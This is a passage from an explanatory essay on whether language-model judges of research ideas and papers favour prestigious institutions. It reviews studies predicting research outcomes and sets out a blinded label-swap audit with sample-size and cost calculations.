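In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can tell which of two ideas will work better. They took pairs of methods from conference papers and checked which one had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that retrieved related papers, it reached 77% on 1,585 newer pairs. An answer counted only if the model picked the same idea whichever was listed first.

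The comparison with human experts is less reliable. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. This seven-pair difference could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of prestige in idea ranking. They added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas. If the system favoured those laboratories, its accuracy should have dropped, but they report that it held up. This is encouraging for the trained system but is only weak evidence about an ordinary prompted model. The system was trained to predict results from summaries of methods, which rarely mention the laboratory behind them, so training probably did little to make it rely on laboratory names.

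Familiarity may matter even when no laboratory is named. When Wen and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-4.1 only the abstracts of related papers, its accuracy was 39% and it leaned towards older ideas. With summaries based on the full papers, its accuracy rose to 53% and it leaned less towards older ideas. Older methods, like established authors, have a longer record in the literature, and a model given little detail may rely on that record.

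Benchmark results are a better target than expert opinion, but they can still reflect prestige. Wen and colleagues compared only methods tested in the same paper, so the same team ran both methods, though it may have worked harder on its own than on a rival's. Mule and colleagues compared results from public leaderboards, which can come from different papers. A rich laboratory may score higher with the same idea because it can afford more training or more careful tuning. A model trained on these results could learn to give higher ratings to the kinds of ideas that rich laboratories work on, even if it is never given their names.

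The small model trained by Mule and colleagues chose the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They checked that wording, length, recency and order did not explain its success. They also removed names from the ideas, but did not test whether the model favoured work from well-resourced laboratories. A first test could compare its accuracy on pairs won by large laboratories and pairs won by small ones.

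### Judges trained on citations or acceptance

Training a judge to predict citations gives it a direct reason to use prestige. In the first section's example, citations equal quality plus prestige plus noise. Even with the names removed, the best forecast is then:

forecast = expected quality given the text + expected prestige given the text

Suppose a model can predict half of the variance in quality from the text, and a quarter of the variance in prestige from the text's topic, style and the size of its experiments. If the two predictions are unrelated, a third of the variance in the citation forecast comes from prestige. The forecast correlates with citations at 0.50 and with quality at 0.58. A judge that used only the quality prediction would correlate with citations at 0.41 and with quality at 0.71. Training on citations therefore favours the forecast that includes prestige, even though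 it is worse at recognising quality.

Some systems, such as the one in *From Newborn to Impact*, take prestige as an explicit input. Unlike with a judge that infers reputation from the text, a user can give every paper the same reputation and see how the ranking changes. Doing so does not remove any prestige the model still picks up from the text.

Past acceptance decisions carry the same risk when reviewers knew or guessed who the authors were. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much larger gap between institutions at ICLR when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision. A developer could train only on papers that had no early preprint, though differences in topic and polish would remain.

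### A check that users can run

A journal, conference or laboratory can test its own judge before relying on it:

1. Collect papers or proposals like those the judge will assess, including many near the cut-off. Keep the prompt, file format and software the same as in real use, since Popov found that a label's effect can depend on how the text reaches the model.
2. Remove names, affiliations, acknowledgements, identifying links and filenames. In a separate session, have the model choose the author from a shortlist. If it does better than chance, blinding has failed for some of the papers.
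3. Make one version with a famous institution, one with an equally famous institution and one with an obscure institution in the same country. For ideas, change the laboratory or product named in the text as well.
4. Run every version in a new conversation and in random order. Run the blinded version at least twice to get the repeat-run baseline.
5. Compare the average scores, then count how many decisions cross the cut-off in each direction.

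The difference between the two famous institutions shows how much a change of name affects the result when both names are prestigious. If the obscure institution does clearly worse than both, the simplest remedy is to hide affiliations from the judge. Telling models to ignore prestige removed only part of the effect when they recommended papers, and checking whether a statistical correction helps requires trusted anchors.

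Popov also suggests averaging the verdicts of several models. This works to the extent that their biases differ. If every model favours the same universities, the average will too.

### How many judgments the check needs

The number of judgments depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest effect worth finding. For two versions of the same texts, the usual formula is:

judgments per version = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / Δ²

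Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores once differences between the texts are removed, and Δ is the smallest effect to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of finding an effect of that size. With σ = 0.536 and Δ = 0.1:

2 × 0.536² × 3.24² / 0.1² ≈ 604

The 0.536 comes from a pilot that Popov ran with Ling 3.0 Flash, a free model. Scores from the three judges in the main experiment varied less. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% of the scores for a given document and label fell within about 0.3 points of their average, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, so about 50 judgments per version would be enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores varied about twice as much, so it would need around 210. A short pilot with the actual judge can therefore save many runs or prevent a test that is too small.

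The formula assumes that the label has the same effect on every text. If the effect varies between papers with a standard deviation of τ, and the judge scores each version r times, the number of papers needed is:

papers = (τ² + 2σ² / r) × 3.24² / Δ²

The table uses τ = 0.4, σ = 0.536 and Δ = 0.1.

| Runs of each version | Papers needed | Total judgments for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 772 | 1,544 |
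| 2 | 470 | 1,880 |
| 5 | 289 | 2,890 |
| 20 | 199 | 7,960 |

A journal with 200 suitable papers could reach the target, but it would need about five times as many judgments as one with 772. With fewer than about 170 papers, no number of runs would be enough.

Counting changed decisions also takes a large sample. Suppose the label changes 10% of decisions, and 70% of those changes favour the famous institution. A 90% chance of distinguishing this from an even split requires about 62 changed decisions, and therefore about 620 papers.

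The cost of this check is modest for most journals and conferences. At AAAI's price of less than a dollar per review, 604 judgments of each of two versions would cost at most about $1,200. Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 short judgments, and at that rate the 1,208 judgments would cost about $4. At these prices, users can repeat the check whenever the model behind their judge changes.
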